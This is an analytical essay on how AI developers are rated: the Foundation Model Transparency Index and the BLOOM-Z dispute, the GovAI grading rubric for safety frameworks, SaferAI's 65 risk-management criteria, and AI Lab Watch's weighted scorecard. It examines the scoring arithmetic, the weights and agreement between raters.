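One of the risk indicators, "Pre-deployment risk evaluation", is whether a developer discloses which outside organisations evaluated its model before release. According to the notes, the developer must name the evaluators, describe the terms of the work (such as who controls publication of the results) and disclose any payment. In the example answer, METR controls what it publishes, shows the developer its results first and receives no money.

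The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that houses the index, gives Claude 4 a score of 0 on this indicator because Anthropic named the evaluators but not the terms. The evaluators listed as evidence are Apollo Research, Eleos AI Research, Deloitte, a US nuclear security agency, and the US and British governments' AI institutes. Much the same list earned the point on the next indicator, which covers only who was contracted to evaluate risks.

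Asking about the terms of outside evaluations is reasonable, since an evaluation means less if the developer can suppress it. But under the notes, a developer also gets the point if it says no outsider evaluated its model. A developer with no outside testing can therefore outscore, on this indicator, one that had half a dozen outside evaluators but didn't disclose their contracts.

Four of the five mitigation indicators have a similar rule. Suppose a developer truthfully announced that it used no outside evaluators and did nothing to reduce its model's risks. It would earn all six points available for outside evaluation and these four mitigation indicators, while Anthropic earned four. That is consistent for an index of disclosure, because readers would know what the developer did and didn't do, but it would be absurd for an index of safety. Such an announcement would also have earned the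 point for letting outsiders reproduce tests of mitigations, which no developer got, so none has tried it.

### How much judgement is left?

In 2023 the two scorers gave the same answer on 85.2% of items before discussion. If both marked 37% of items as met, the final average that year, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.68. Agreement was 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, which left 138 disagreements in 2025, or about 11 per developer.

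The Anthropic report shows that scoring a yes-or-no indicator can require judgement. Anthropic wrote that its data cleaning methods included deduplication and classification, and the scorers gave it a 0, partly because "including" left open whether there were others. Yet they gave it a 1 for reporting how well its mitigations work, although it had published before-and-after results for most of them but not all. Both decisions are defensible, but they apply different standards of completeness.

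The yes/no format also gives no credit for partial disclosure. To earn the point for basic model properties, a developer must disclose five things, including the model's size and architecture. Anthropic disclosed the kinds of input and output but withheld size and architecture, and got a 0. It argued that the team should either award the point or split the indicator. It also complained that the next indicator, on detailed architecture, covers the same information, so a developer that withholds its architecture loses two points.

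Readers can follow these arguments because the team publishes the evidence, the score and the reason for every item. Someone who disagrees with a score can point to the exact sentence they think is wrong, which isn't possible with a confidential letter grade. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports for all 13 companies.

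Scores change considerably once developers respond. Wan and colleagues found that companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 items each in 2025, and that scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. From fourth place to tenth, neighbouring developers are only one to five points apart, so whether a company responds can easily change its rank. Of the six companies that wrote no report, Wan and colleagues name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as engaging with their draft scores. The other four finished in the bottom four places.

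### The 2025 results, and what the totals hide

The last column below adds up the published scores for risks, mitigations and monitoring after release. Wan and colleagues don't report this subtotal themselves.

| Developer | Total (of 100) | Who wrote the report | Risks, mitigations and monitoring (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | 16 |
| Writer | 72 | Company | 10 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | 11 |
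| Anthropic | 46 | Index team | 11 |
| Google | 41 | Company | 6 |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | 9 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | 12 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | Company | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team | 4 |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | Index team | 0 |

The average score is 40.7, and IBM's 95 is the highest in any edition. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask how a supplier built its model. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, rank between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one.

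IBM may also have had less to lose by being open. It said its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million, a small sum by the standards of the largest developers. According to Wan and colleagues, developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

Readers can learn little from a developer's total about which things it discloses. OpenAI scores 35 and DeepSeek 32, but Wan and colleagues report that the two companies got the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators, which means they have just ten disclosures in common. DeepSeek reveals a fair amount about its model's architecture and computing hardware, where OpenAI scores zero. OpenAI has 12 points to DeepSeek's 2 on risks, mitigations and monitoring. An engineer who wants to rebuild a model and a regulator who wants to know about safeguards would rank the two companies in opposite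 orders.

Anthropic and OpenAI score the same on 85 of the 100 indicators. Of the other 15, Anthropic meets 13 and OpenAI meets two, which cover its data deletion policy and its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic would therefore stay ahead under almost any choice of weights. OpenAI would overtake it only if those two indicators together counted for more than Anthropic's 13.

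However, none of those thirteen is among the 17 items on risks, mitigations and monitoring. The two companies' results on those 17 differ only on the bug bounty, which puts OpenAI one point ahead. Anthropic's 11-point lead overall comes from being more open about matters such as training data, access for researchers and how people use its models, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic is more open about safety.

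Google scores 41 and Amazon 39, and again only the individual indicators show why. The two companies differ on eighteen indicators, of which Google satisfies ten and Amazon eight. Which company is more transparent depends on how much a reader cares about each of those eighteen.

### What everyone discloses, and what nobody does

All 13 developers meet four of the indicators. They publish terms of use, a log of changes to the model, a policy on who may use it and a policy on what people may use it for. Most companies would publish these ordinary commercial documents even without an index.

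Twelve of the 13 developers publish results from tests of their models' abilities, which help sell the product. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for testing for risks before release and publishing the results at launch.

No developer reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to demonstrate its model's capabilities, although training on the test questions inflates a model's score. Nor does any developer publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of mitigations. IBM missed only five indicators in 2025, so at most five were missed by every developer, compared with 18 in 2023. Only IBM met six of the others, including those for disclosing its sources of licensed data, its training code and a risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce. Without IBM, between eight and eleven indicators would have been missed by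 every developer.

### Did developers become less open in 2025?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The team presented the fall as a decline in transparency.

Nine developers appear in both editions. Wan and colleagues give enough figures to work out that the nine averaged about 55 in 2024, and they averaged 49 in 2025. The fall of 17 points then breaks down roughly as follows:

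- 3 points came from the departure of five developers that had averaged about 63.
- 5 to 6 points came from lower scores among the nine that stayed.
- 8 to 9 points came from the arrival of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

Only the second of these figures could reflect a change in anyone's behaviour, and Mistral accounts for most of it. Mistral's score dropped by 37 points when its leading model changed from one that anyone could download to one that the public can't, and when it stopped writing its own report. The other eight companies' scores fell by an average of about 2 points, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 29 points for Meta to a gain of 31 for IBM.

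The indicators also changed, and only nine of the 100 are the same as in 2024. The team derived 36 from old ones by rewording, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 from scratch. It deliberately made several indicators harder to satisfy. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". Developers must now list the capabilities they trained the model for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

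Individual disclosures are better evidence of a real decline, because readers can compare them without trusting the scoring. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but later stopped giving a figure. According to Stanford University (2025), Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took up the matter. Some large developers did become less open about some things, but a fall of 17 points greatly overstates the decline.

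The rise from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 had a different cause. The 100 questions stayed the same, but the team began asking companies to submit reports instead of searching for all the information itself. Companies used the reports to make new information public on an average of 16.6 items. This helped readers, and the index deserves credit for it. But the rise shows what companies will disclose when asked, not how their habits changed over seven months.

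The share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% (seven of 23) in 2025, as Bommasani and colleagues note on the index's website. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere declined and received no score, but the team scored xAI and Mistral without their help because it considered them too important to leave out. Scoring the nine returning developers on both the old and new questions would have taken extra work, but it would have shown how much the new wording affected the scores.

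### The advantage of writing your own report

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25, partly because open companies are more willing to write reports. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or a change log, which the team could find without help. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six, and the rest averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that writing the report itself adds many points.

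The main reason is that a company can include unpublished information in its report, such as an organisation chart or a training budget, that an outsider can't find. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

Outsiders also miss public information. The team had an AI agent search the same companies' websites, and for each company it found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators. It missed information that they had found on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers checked its findings before adding them to the reports.

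Writing a report doesn't guarantee a good score. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta each wrote one and averaged 36.5, ten points below Anthropic, which didn't write a report but did discuss its draft scores with the team at length.

### The BLOOM-Z dispute

The most detailed criticism of the index, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), appeared within days of the first edition. Lambert wrote it with three co-authors, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases its models openly, posted a slightly milder version on its blog.

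The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a language model that BigScience, an open research collaboration, built and released for free. The index listed it under Hugging Face, the company that hosts it, which ranked second of ten. BLOOM-Z averaged 52% across the index's 13 main topics, but the critics rescored it at 85% (87% in Lambert's first version). They disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so they had an interest in the result, but readers can check many of their corrections against public documents.

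The critics complained that more than ten of the questions made no sense for a research project, such as what share of the applications built on the model belongs to each market sector. People who give a model away don't track what others do with it, and the critics thought that trying to would be a breach of trust. Lambert added that a small group of named individuals had done the data work for BLOOM-Z, so answering the question about wages would have meant publishing their pay. The index team offered points to any developer that said it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI replied that researchers can't be expected to disclaim in advance everything that someone might ask about.

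The complaint is fair, but it explains only a small part of the gap between the two scores. Leaving out ten inapplicable items would raise 52% to about 58%, and leaving out twenty would raise it to 65%. To reach 85%, the critics also had to overturn scores on questions that did apply. They argued that the scorers had missed where the BLOOM-Z paper said who owned the computers, and had wrongly deducted at least seven points for policies that the model's licence already covered. A published record allows people to settle such disputes about evidence one at a time.

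The critics' deeper objection was that a company could win points through paperwork. GPT-4 scored 48%, including half the points for training methods and basic model properties, although OpenAI's technical report had withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method. Releasing the weights and training data lets outsiders verify a developer's claims, but by the critics' count it was worth 3 points in 100. They called the index "mostly pay-to-win", because a large company can hire people to write a document for every item. They also invoked Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.

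Some of their criticisms were about the arithmetic. Several topics appeared in more than one question, which gave them extra weight that no one had justified. For example, there were separate items for describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them and having a third party evaluate them. The critics also wanted the index to show scorers' disagreements as error bars and to report how much scores changed after developers objected.

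### The authors' case, and what they changed

Bommasani and colleagues designed the index to track companies over time, which is why BLOOM-Z appeared under a company's name. They argued that the indicators were realistic because at least one developer met 82 of the 100, and more than one met 71. They let all ten developers contest their scores, and eight did. They also acknowledged, in passages that EleutherAI quotes in criticizing the index, that transparency is not the same as responsibility and that companies can game it.

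The later editions answered a good part of the critique, and Lambert was one of three outside researchers who reviewed the 2025 indicators.

| Objection in 2023 | What changed by 2025 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers miss published documents | Developers can write their own reports | The team still has to search on behalf of those that don't |
| Developers can't know some answers, such as energy use in a rented data centre | A developer can earn the point by saying so and naming who has the information | A point may come with no information |
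| Vague statements earn points | Stricter notes, with examples | Scorers still differ on how complete an answer must be |
| Open release counts for little | New items on training code and on describing data well enough to replicate it | Releasing the weights still earns one point on the item about weights |
| Nobody can see how far objections move scores | Wan and colleagues publish the average change | Totals still have no error bars |

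The stricter questions have made points harder to earn. GPT-4 earned half the points for basic model properties in 2023, but OpenAI's o3 earned none of the four for model information in 2025. The 2025 edition also avoids the problem of inapplicable items by leaving out research groups like BigScience, which was previously judged as if it were a business. Every developer in that edition is a company rated on its own model.

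The worry about paperwork is harder to dismiss, because a high score on a topic doesn't guarantee that a company has disclosed much about it. Writer, which makes AI tools for businesses, scored 100% on usage data, yet Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its leading model. The new rule on unavailable information probably explains the score, since Writer said that it lacks such data from the businesses that deploy its models. A similar rule lets a developer earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Both rules are fair to companies that don't have the information or can't share it.

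IBM, which scored 95, copied the format of the team's example in almost every answer, as the critics predicted a company would once it had a list to work through. But IBM also released weights and code and published its costs, energy use and licensed data sources. The public gets these things even if a company publishes them only to win points. Gaming does much more harm on items that a company can satisfy with well-chosen words than on those that require a number, a file or a name.

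The index team's centre at Stanford has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. Wan and colleagues say that none of this affected the results. Readers who suspect that the partnership helped IBM can check each of IBM's 95 points.

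## Grading safety frameworks against written criteria

A developer can earn points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index by disclosing that it does nothing about a risk, but someone rating safety has to judge how good the company's answer is. An expert panel can do that, but outsiders can't see how it reached its grades. Two schemes for rating safety frameworks try to combine judgement with written standards by fixing the criteria in advance and letting the rater choose among several levels for each one. One has seven broad criteria and letter grades, and the other has 65 narrow criteria and percentages.

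### Seven criteria, six grades

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed the broad scheme in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, when only four developers had published a framework. They wrote the rubric at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, for governments, academics and civil society groups to use.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
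|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would risks stay acceptable? | 3 |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail? | 4 |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | 3 |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | 4 |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the staff responsible have the resources and independence they need? | 2 |
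| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties review the framework and audit its use? | 2 |

The 21 indicators are prompts for the grader. Under robustness, for example, a grader considers safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revisions, then gives a single grade from A to F (including E).

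The description of each grade covers how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort matches the stakes. This makes the scale stricter than it looks. A C means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but with slightly too little effort for the danger involved, so B is effectively the lowest passing grade. The three parts can also support different grades. A small company might work very hard on a framework that still has major gaps, and the rubric has no rule for which part should take priority.

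Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric, including a survey and a Delphi study. In the survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion, and the organisers report the averages and perhaps the spread. A Delphi study starts with the same survey. Participants then see the group's grades and anonymous summaries of the reasons for them, discuss them in a workshop, and may change their own grades. Participants might move towards the best-known expert's view instead of the best argument, which organisers could guard against by publishing the grades from before and after the workshop.

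The third method is an audit, in which the graders see confidential documents and interview staff. It costs more and works only if the company cooperates. But Alaga and colleagues think this access helps most with four of the seven criteria: credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Outsiders answering a survey would have to guess much of the answer on each of these. For instance, they can read who is responsible for a safety decision, but they can't easily tell whether the product team overrules that person.

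### Why not grade every indicator, or give one grade?

Alaga and colleagues recommend grading the seven criteria because grading all 21 indicators would often take too long and a single overall grade would lose important detail.

The argument about time depends on who does the grading. An expert grading 12 frameworks would give 84 grades under the recommended method and 252 if every indicator were graded separately. Unpaid professors may well refuse to give 252 grades, but a small research team can manage it. SaferAI's team has since produced 780 scores for 12 frameworks.

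A better argument for grading the criteria is that the indicators can't simply be added up. Alaga and colleagues regard expert opinion as weaker evidence of credibility than experiments or case studies. They also warn that the drawbacks of extra safety margins can outweigh the reduction in risk. A grader who judges the criterion as a whole can allow for both. But a company with a D for robustness doesn't know whether its safety margins or its stress tests were the problem. Written reasons would mostly solve this, but they are optional in the proposed survey.

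The case against a single grade is stronger. Alaga and colleagues imagine a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. If A is worth 5 points and F is worth 0, its average is

(2 × 0 + 5 × 5) / 7 = 3.57

which is between a B and a C, for a framework that wouldn't keep anyone safe. Their own table of invented grades has a milder case. The best of its five frameworks averages exactly a C, although it has a D for credibility and an E for feasibility, because it does so well on transparency and outside scrutiny.

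Some of the criteria also conflict. A framework with almost no commitments is easy to follow, so it should do well on feasibility and badly on credibility. An average would make the framework look mediocre, so readers need to see both grades.

Alaga and colleagues expect readers to average the seven grades anyway, so they suggest that someone work out a better formula. They offer one that multiplies the three categories:

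(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

Multiplying the scores stops a framework with zero for effectiveness from making up for it elsewhere. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because together they multiply every framework's score by the same number, w₁w₂w₃. To make effectiveness count for more, the weights would have to be exponents, as in effectiveness^w₁ × adherence^w₂ × assurance^w₃.

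Alaga and colleagues didn't apply the rubric, so we don't yet know how closely two graders would agree. They expected graders to have trouble with the middle grades and with abstract ideas such as robustness, and they encouraged others to write indicators that are easier to assess.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI took that approach, adapting their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Broadly, a company should work out what could go wrong, state the most risk it will accept, and choose measurable warning signs. It should then specify the protection required for each warning sign, and say who decides and who checks. The standard is deliberately higher than current practice in AI, so a low score shows how far a company is behind older industries as well as its competitors.

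Raters give each criterion a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because, according to Stelling and colleagues, distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider". Only 16 of the 780 scores are 90% or higher.

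The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification (9 criteria): which risks the company covers, how it looks for unknown ones, and how it models the path from a model's abilities to harm
- Risk analysis and evaluation (15): how much risk it accepts, which warning signs it uses, and the protection each one requires
- Risk treatment (21): security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and continued monitoring
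- Risk governance (20): decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency

Weighting each dimension at 25% prevents a topic from gaining importance just because it has more questions, as happens in the transparency index. But it gives individual criteria very unequal weights. On average, a criterion is worth 2.8% of the total in risk identification and 1.2% in risk treatment. The two largest, on covering the known risks and on justifying any omissions, are worth 5% each. A commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings is worth less than 0.2%. Stelling and colleagues based the weights on their own view of what matters for risk management. They publish all of them, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the totals.

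Some criteria can be met in more than one way. On security, for example, a company can describe its measures precisely and give evidence that they are enough, or it can have outsiders verify them. The score is whichever route gives more:

security score = max(0.6a + 0.4b, c)

where a is the score for precise description, b for evidence and c for outside verification. Amazon scored 90%, 50% and 0%, so its result is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse.

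The rule is fair in principle, since the routes serve the same purpose. In practice, outside verification never gave the higher figure for any of the 12 companies on either topic. OpenAI scored 25% for it on both topics, which didn't raise its result because its other route scored 40%. Companies therefore have no incentive under this scoring to add a modest amount of outside verification, which few of them have.

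### From a sentence to a share of the total

One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, at least in words and for every kind of risk it covers. The definition can be a scenario. Meta's framework lists catastrophic outcomes that the company "must strive to prevent" in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75%, the highest score on this criterion.

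That score then passes through four rounds of averaging:

| Level | Calculation | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance defined in words | Rater's judgement | 75% |
| Tolerance defined, in words or numbers | Mean of 75, 10 and 0 | 28% |
| Setting a tolerance, including the process for choosing it | 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 0 | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29 | 27% |
| Total | Mean of 23, 27, 20 and 15 | 21% |

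The criterion makes up 2.3% of the total (33% of 80% of 35% of 25%), so Meta's score of 75% on it contributes 1.7 of the company's 21 points.

A stricter rater might have chosen 50%, because an outcome that a company wants to prevent is not quite a limit on risk. It does not set how likely the outcome may become before the company stops. Choosing 50% would lower Meta's score by about 0.6 points. A one-step change from 50% to 75% on either of the two largest criteria would raise a company's score by 1.25 points.

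### The 2025 results

The last column below counts the criteria on which each developer scored 50% or more. Stelling and colleagues don't report this count, but it follows from their published scores.

| Developer | Total | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Criteria at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 29 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 23 |
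| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 18 |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 14 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 13 |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 11 |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 11 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 12 |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 5 |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 4 |
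| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 4 |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | – |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks score one point apart but have different strengths. OpenAI's scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, and Anthropic's on treating them and on governance. With equal weights, Anthropic ranks first. OpenAI would overtake it if identification and analysis together counted for more than about 57% of the total instead of 50%, a reasonable choice for someone who thinks a company can't treat a risk it hasn't understood.

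G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, ranks third because of its governance score. It averages 20% on the other three dimensions, while Meta and Google DeepMind each average 23%. Microsoft and Amazon have the same total, but Microsoft says very little about identifying risks, while Amazon's scores are more even across the dimensions.

Even within a single dimension, a company's scores can differ widely. Amazon's 23% for treatment includes the best security score of the twelve (74%) and 8% for continued monitoring. OpenAI's 35% for governance includes 90% for its board committee on safety and 0% for internal audit. Someone who wants to know whether a company has a particular protection has to check the individual criteria.

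The scores on individual criteria also show weaknesses common to all the companies. Nine companies score 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three score no more than 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%. No company commits to letting outside evaluators write their findings without interference. On nine of the 65 criteria, which together make up 13% of the total, no company scores above 10%.

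### Is 54% within reach?

Stelling and colleagues also calculate what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, with 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. They suggest that good governance practices already exist but companies haven't adopted them, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still need to be invented.

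The 54% is a useful reply to companies that call stronger commitments impractical, since some competitor has already published each one. But it is probably a bit too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores favors those that raters set too high by mistake. If twelve frameworks were equally good on some criterion and raters scored each one a step too high one time in ten, at least one would get an inflated score 72% of the time, and the imaginary company would receive that score.

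Copying a commitment is also easier than keeping it. Stelling and colleagues note that 16 of the 65 best answers come only from companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Leading developers might learn from these answers, or companies with weaker models may find it easy to make promises that they don't expect to have to act on.

The contrast between governance and the other dimensions may also come from who scored them. One researcher gave the first scores for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave them for governance. Two colleagues reviewed the scores, but they were checking for consistency between companies. If the governance rater was more willing to award 75% or 90%, governance would have higher top scores even if its practices were no more mature. The two researchers could have tested this by each scoring a few of the other's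 criteria.

### Would a plain checklist give the same ranking?

The last column of the table is a rough test of how much the seven-level scale and the weights affect the ranking. It counts the criteria on which each company scored at least 50%, with every criterion weighted equally. This simple checklist puts the 12 frameworks in nearly the same order as the full system. Google DeepMind moves ahead of Meta, where some other ratings also put it, and NVIDIA moves ahead of Amazon, but no company moves more than two places.

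The ranking changes considerably under a stricter cutoff, where an item counts as met only at 75% or more. Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first with 11 items each, and Microsoft rises from joint sixth to third with nine. Google DeepMind falls from fifth to joint ninth with two, because it has many moderately good answers but few very good ones. The choice of cutoff matters far more here than the choice between graded and yes/no scoring.

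This only partly tests a checklist, because the raters had already thought in terms of seven levels. People who answer yes or no from the start might set a different threshold for a yes. A checklist would also miss some progress. A company that went from silence on a topic to a partial commitment would move from 0% to 25% on SaferAI's scale but would still fail the checklist item.

### How much would another team's scores differ?

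Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, or roughly 130 words for each score. Published reasons let readers judge whether a score is defensible, but two different scores can both be defensible. Without a figure for agreement between the raters, readers cannot tell how large the scoring error is or whether it exceeds the one-point gap at the top.

Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet for the July 2025 AI Safety Index, used SaferAI's criteria and gave OpenAI 50% for covering the known risks and 10% for justifying what it left out. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 75% and 50%. They name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the study. Unless the July scores were for an older version of OpenAI's framework, then, the raters had changed their minds. These two changes alone added 3.25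 points to OpenAI's total, three times Anthropic's lead. Over the same period, Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% to 23%.

Revising a score after more thought is reasonable, and the later scores may well be better. But if the same organisation can change a company's score by three points, a different team presumably could too, so gaps of one or two points in the table are best treated as ties. The nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42 is much harder to explain by scoring error.

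The published detail also lets outsiders check the grading for mistakes. One criterion requires a company to justify leaving out any major risk. Under the written rule, a company can meet it by covering all the listed risks and breaking loss of control down further. Stelling and colleagues say only Google DeepMind covers all the suggested areas, and they praise it for breaking down loss of control. Yet they give it 10% on this criterion, perhaps because they thought its breakdown was too thin. A score of 75% would have raised Google DeepMind's total by more than three points and put it in fourth place.

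The table also seems to contain an arithmetic error. The subtotal for warning signs gives 45% of the weight to thresholds described in words, 45% to numerical thresholds and 10% to monitoring of outside conditions. Cohere scored 10%, 0% and 10%, which makes 5.5%, but the table shows 15%. Several other companies' subtotals are also too high, including Meta's. Correcting them would change no company's total by more than about half a point.

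SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it rated, G42's, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. G42 came third and received five of the 16 scores of 90% or higher, more than any other company. Readers can fairly easily check for favouritism by comparing the scores with the quoted passages, some of which plainly support a high mark. For example, G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance and has a named management committee for AI risk. It's harder to allow for the advantage of advice from people who know what the raters want to see. An outside team could have scored G42, or SaferAI could have left it out of the ranking and still published its scores. Leaving it out would only lower the 54% ceiling to about 52%.

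### What a written commitment is worth

Stelling and colleagues set out to assess the presence of commitments, not their quality. Their raters still judge how well a developer describes its process, though not the quality of the process itself. The description of a 90% score mentions "mastery of the subject", and OpenAI earned 90% partly for its expert description of methods for drawing out a model's full abilities.

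xAI and OpenAI each scored 50% for defining their risk tolerance in words. xAI's framework sets its line for deliberate misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's line is far stricter where it applies, though xAI has none for loss of control. Strictness earns no credit under this criterion. Similarly, Anthropic scored 75% for outside audits that check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures kept risks low.

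Alaga and colleagues address this gap in their question about credibility, where they ask whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Stelling and colleagues expect that frameworks with high scores on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics like this one. That seems likely for transparency and outside scrutiny, but less likely for feasibility, where demanding commitments can lower the grade. Nobody has tested it for credibility. To combine the two methods, a panel could grade the seven criteria using SaferAI's quotations as evidence, with an audit where the company allows it.

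A framework's score does not show whether the company follows the framework. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the International AI Safety Report, describes implementation of the twelve frameworks as mixed. A score can also be too low if a company has careful staff but has published only a short document.

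News coverage can easily confuse what companies commit to with what they do. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a report on SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, explained a score of 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. The scale's wording encourages that reading because its upper levels refer to how complete "implementation" appears to be. Changing the word to "commitment" would help prevent this confusion.

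One big advantage of rating documents rather than conduct is that outsiders can compare two versions line by line. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI says only that it may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, but its replacement refers to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered the relevant scores in both cases. The companies may have changed only their public wording and not what they do, but neither explained the changes, and someone reading only the new version would not have noticed them.

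A total score can still make an important retreat look small. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original framework included a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring, and explained its reasons at length. SaferAI's criterion on pausing is worth 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had scored 50% on it. Losing that credit would take 1.6 points off Anthropic's 34%, just enough to put OpenAI first if nothing else in the two frameworks had changed. But a reader who saw only the drop from 34% to 33% would have little reason to suspect that Anthropic had abandoned this commitment.

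## One evaluator's weighted scorecard: AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard of what leading developers do to prevent extreme risks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI governance, chose its criteria, weights and scores himself, whereas SaferAI had four people write or review its scores for safety frameworks. He launched the site in April 2024 with no funding and no organisation behind it. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he wrote that he had originally wanted public attention but realised a few weeks before the launch that he wouldn't get much. He went ahead largely to find out whether the project was worth continuing.

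He redid the content from scratch in May 2025 and stopped maintaining the site that September. Reletter's mid-2026 *AI Lab Watch* listing has no issue of the accompanying newsletter after that month.

### How the scores were built

Stein-Perlman listed actions a developer could take, grouped them into categories, and scored each developer using public information. Readers could click a row to see what a category involved, a column to see a company's record, or a cell to see the details behind a score.

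The criteria and the categories both had weights. According to AI Lab Watch (2025), a weight reflected both how important something currently was for safety and how much the criteria could reveal about it. Combining the two makes the weights harder to dispute. For example, planning's weight of 6% of the total could mean that planning matters little, or that it matters a lot but outsiders can't see much of it.

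The scores below are from July 13, 2025. The last column, which is not Stein-Perlman's, multiplies each category's weight by the gap between its highest and lowest scores. The result is the largest difference, in points, that the category makes between any two developers' totals.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek | Largest effect on a gap |
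|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 11.9 |
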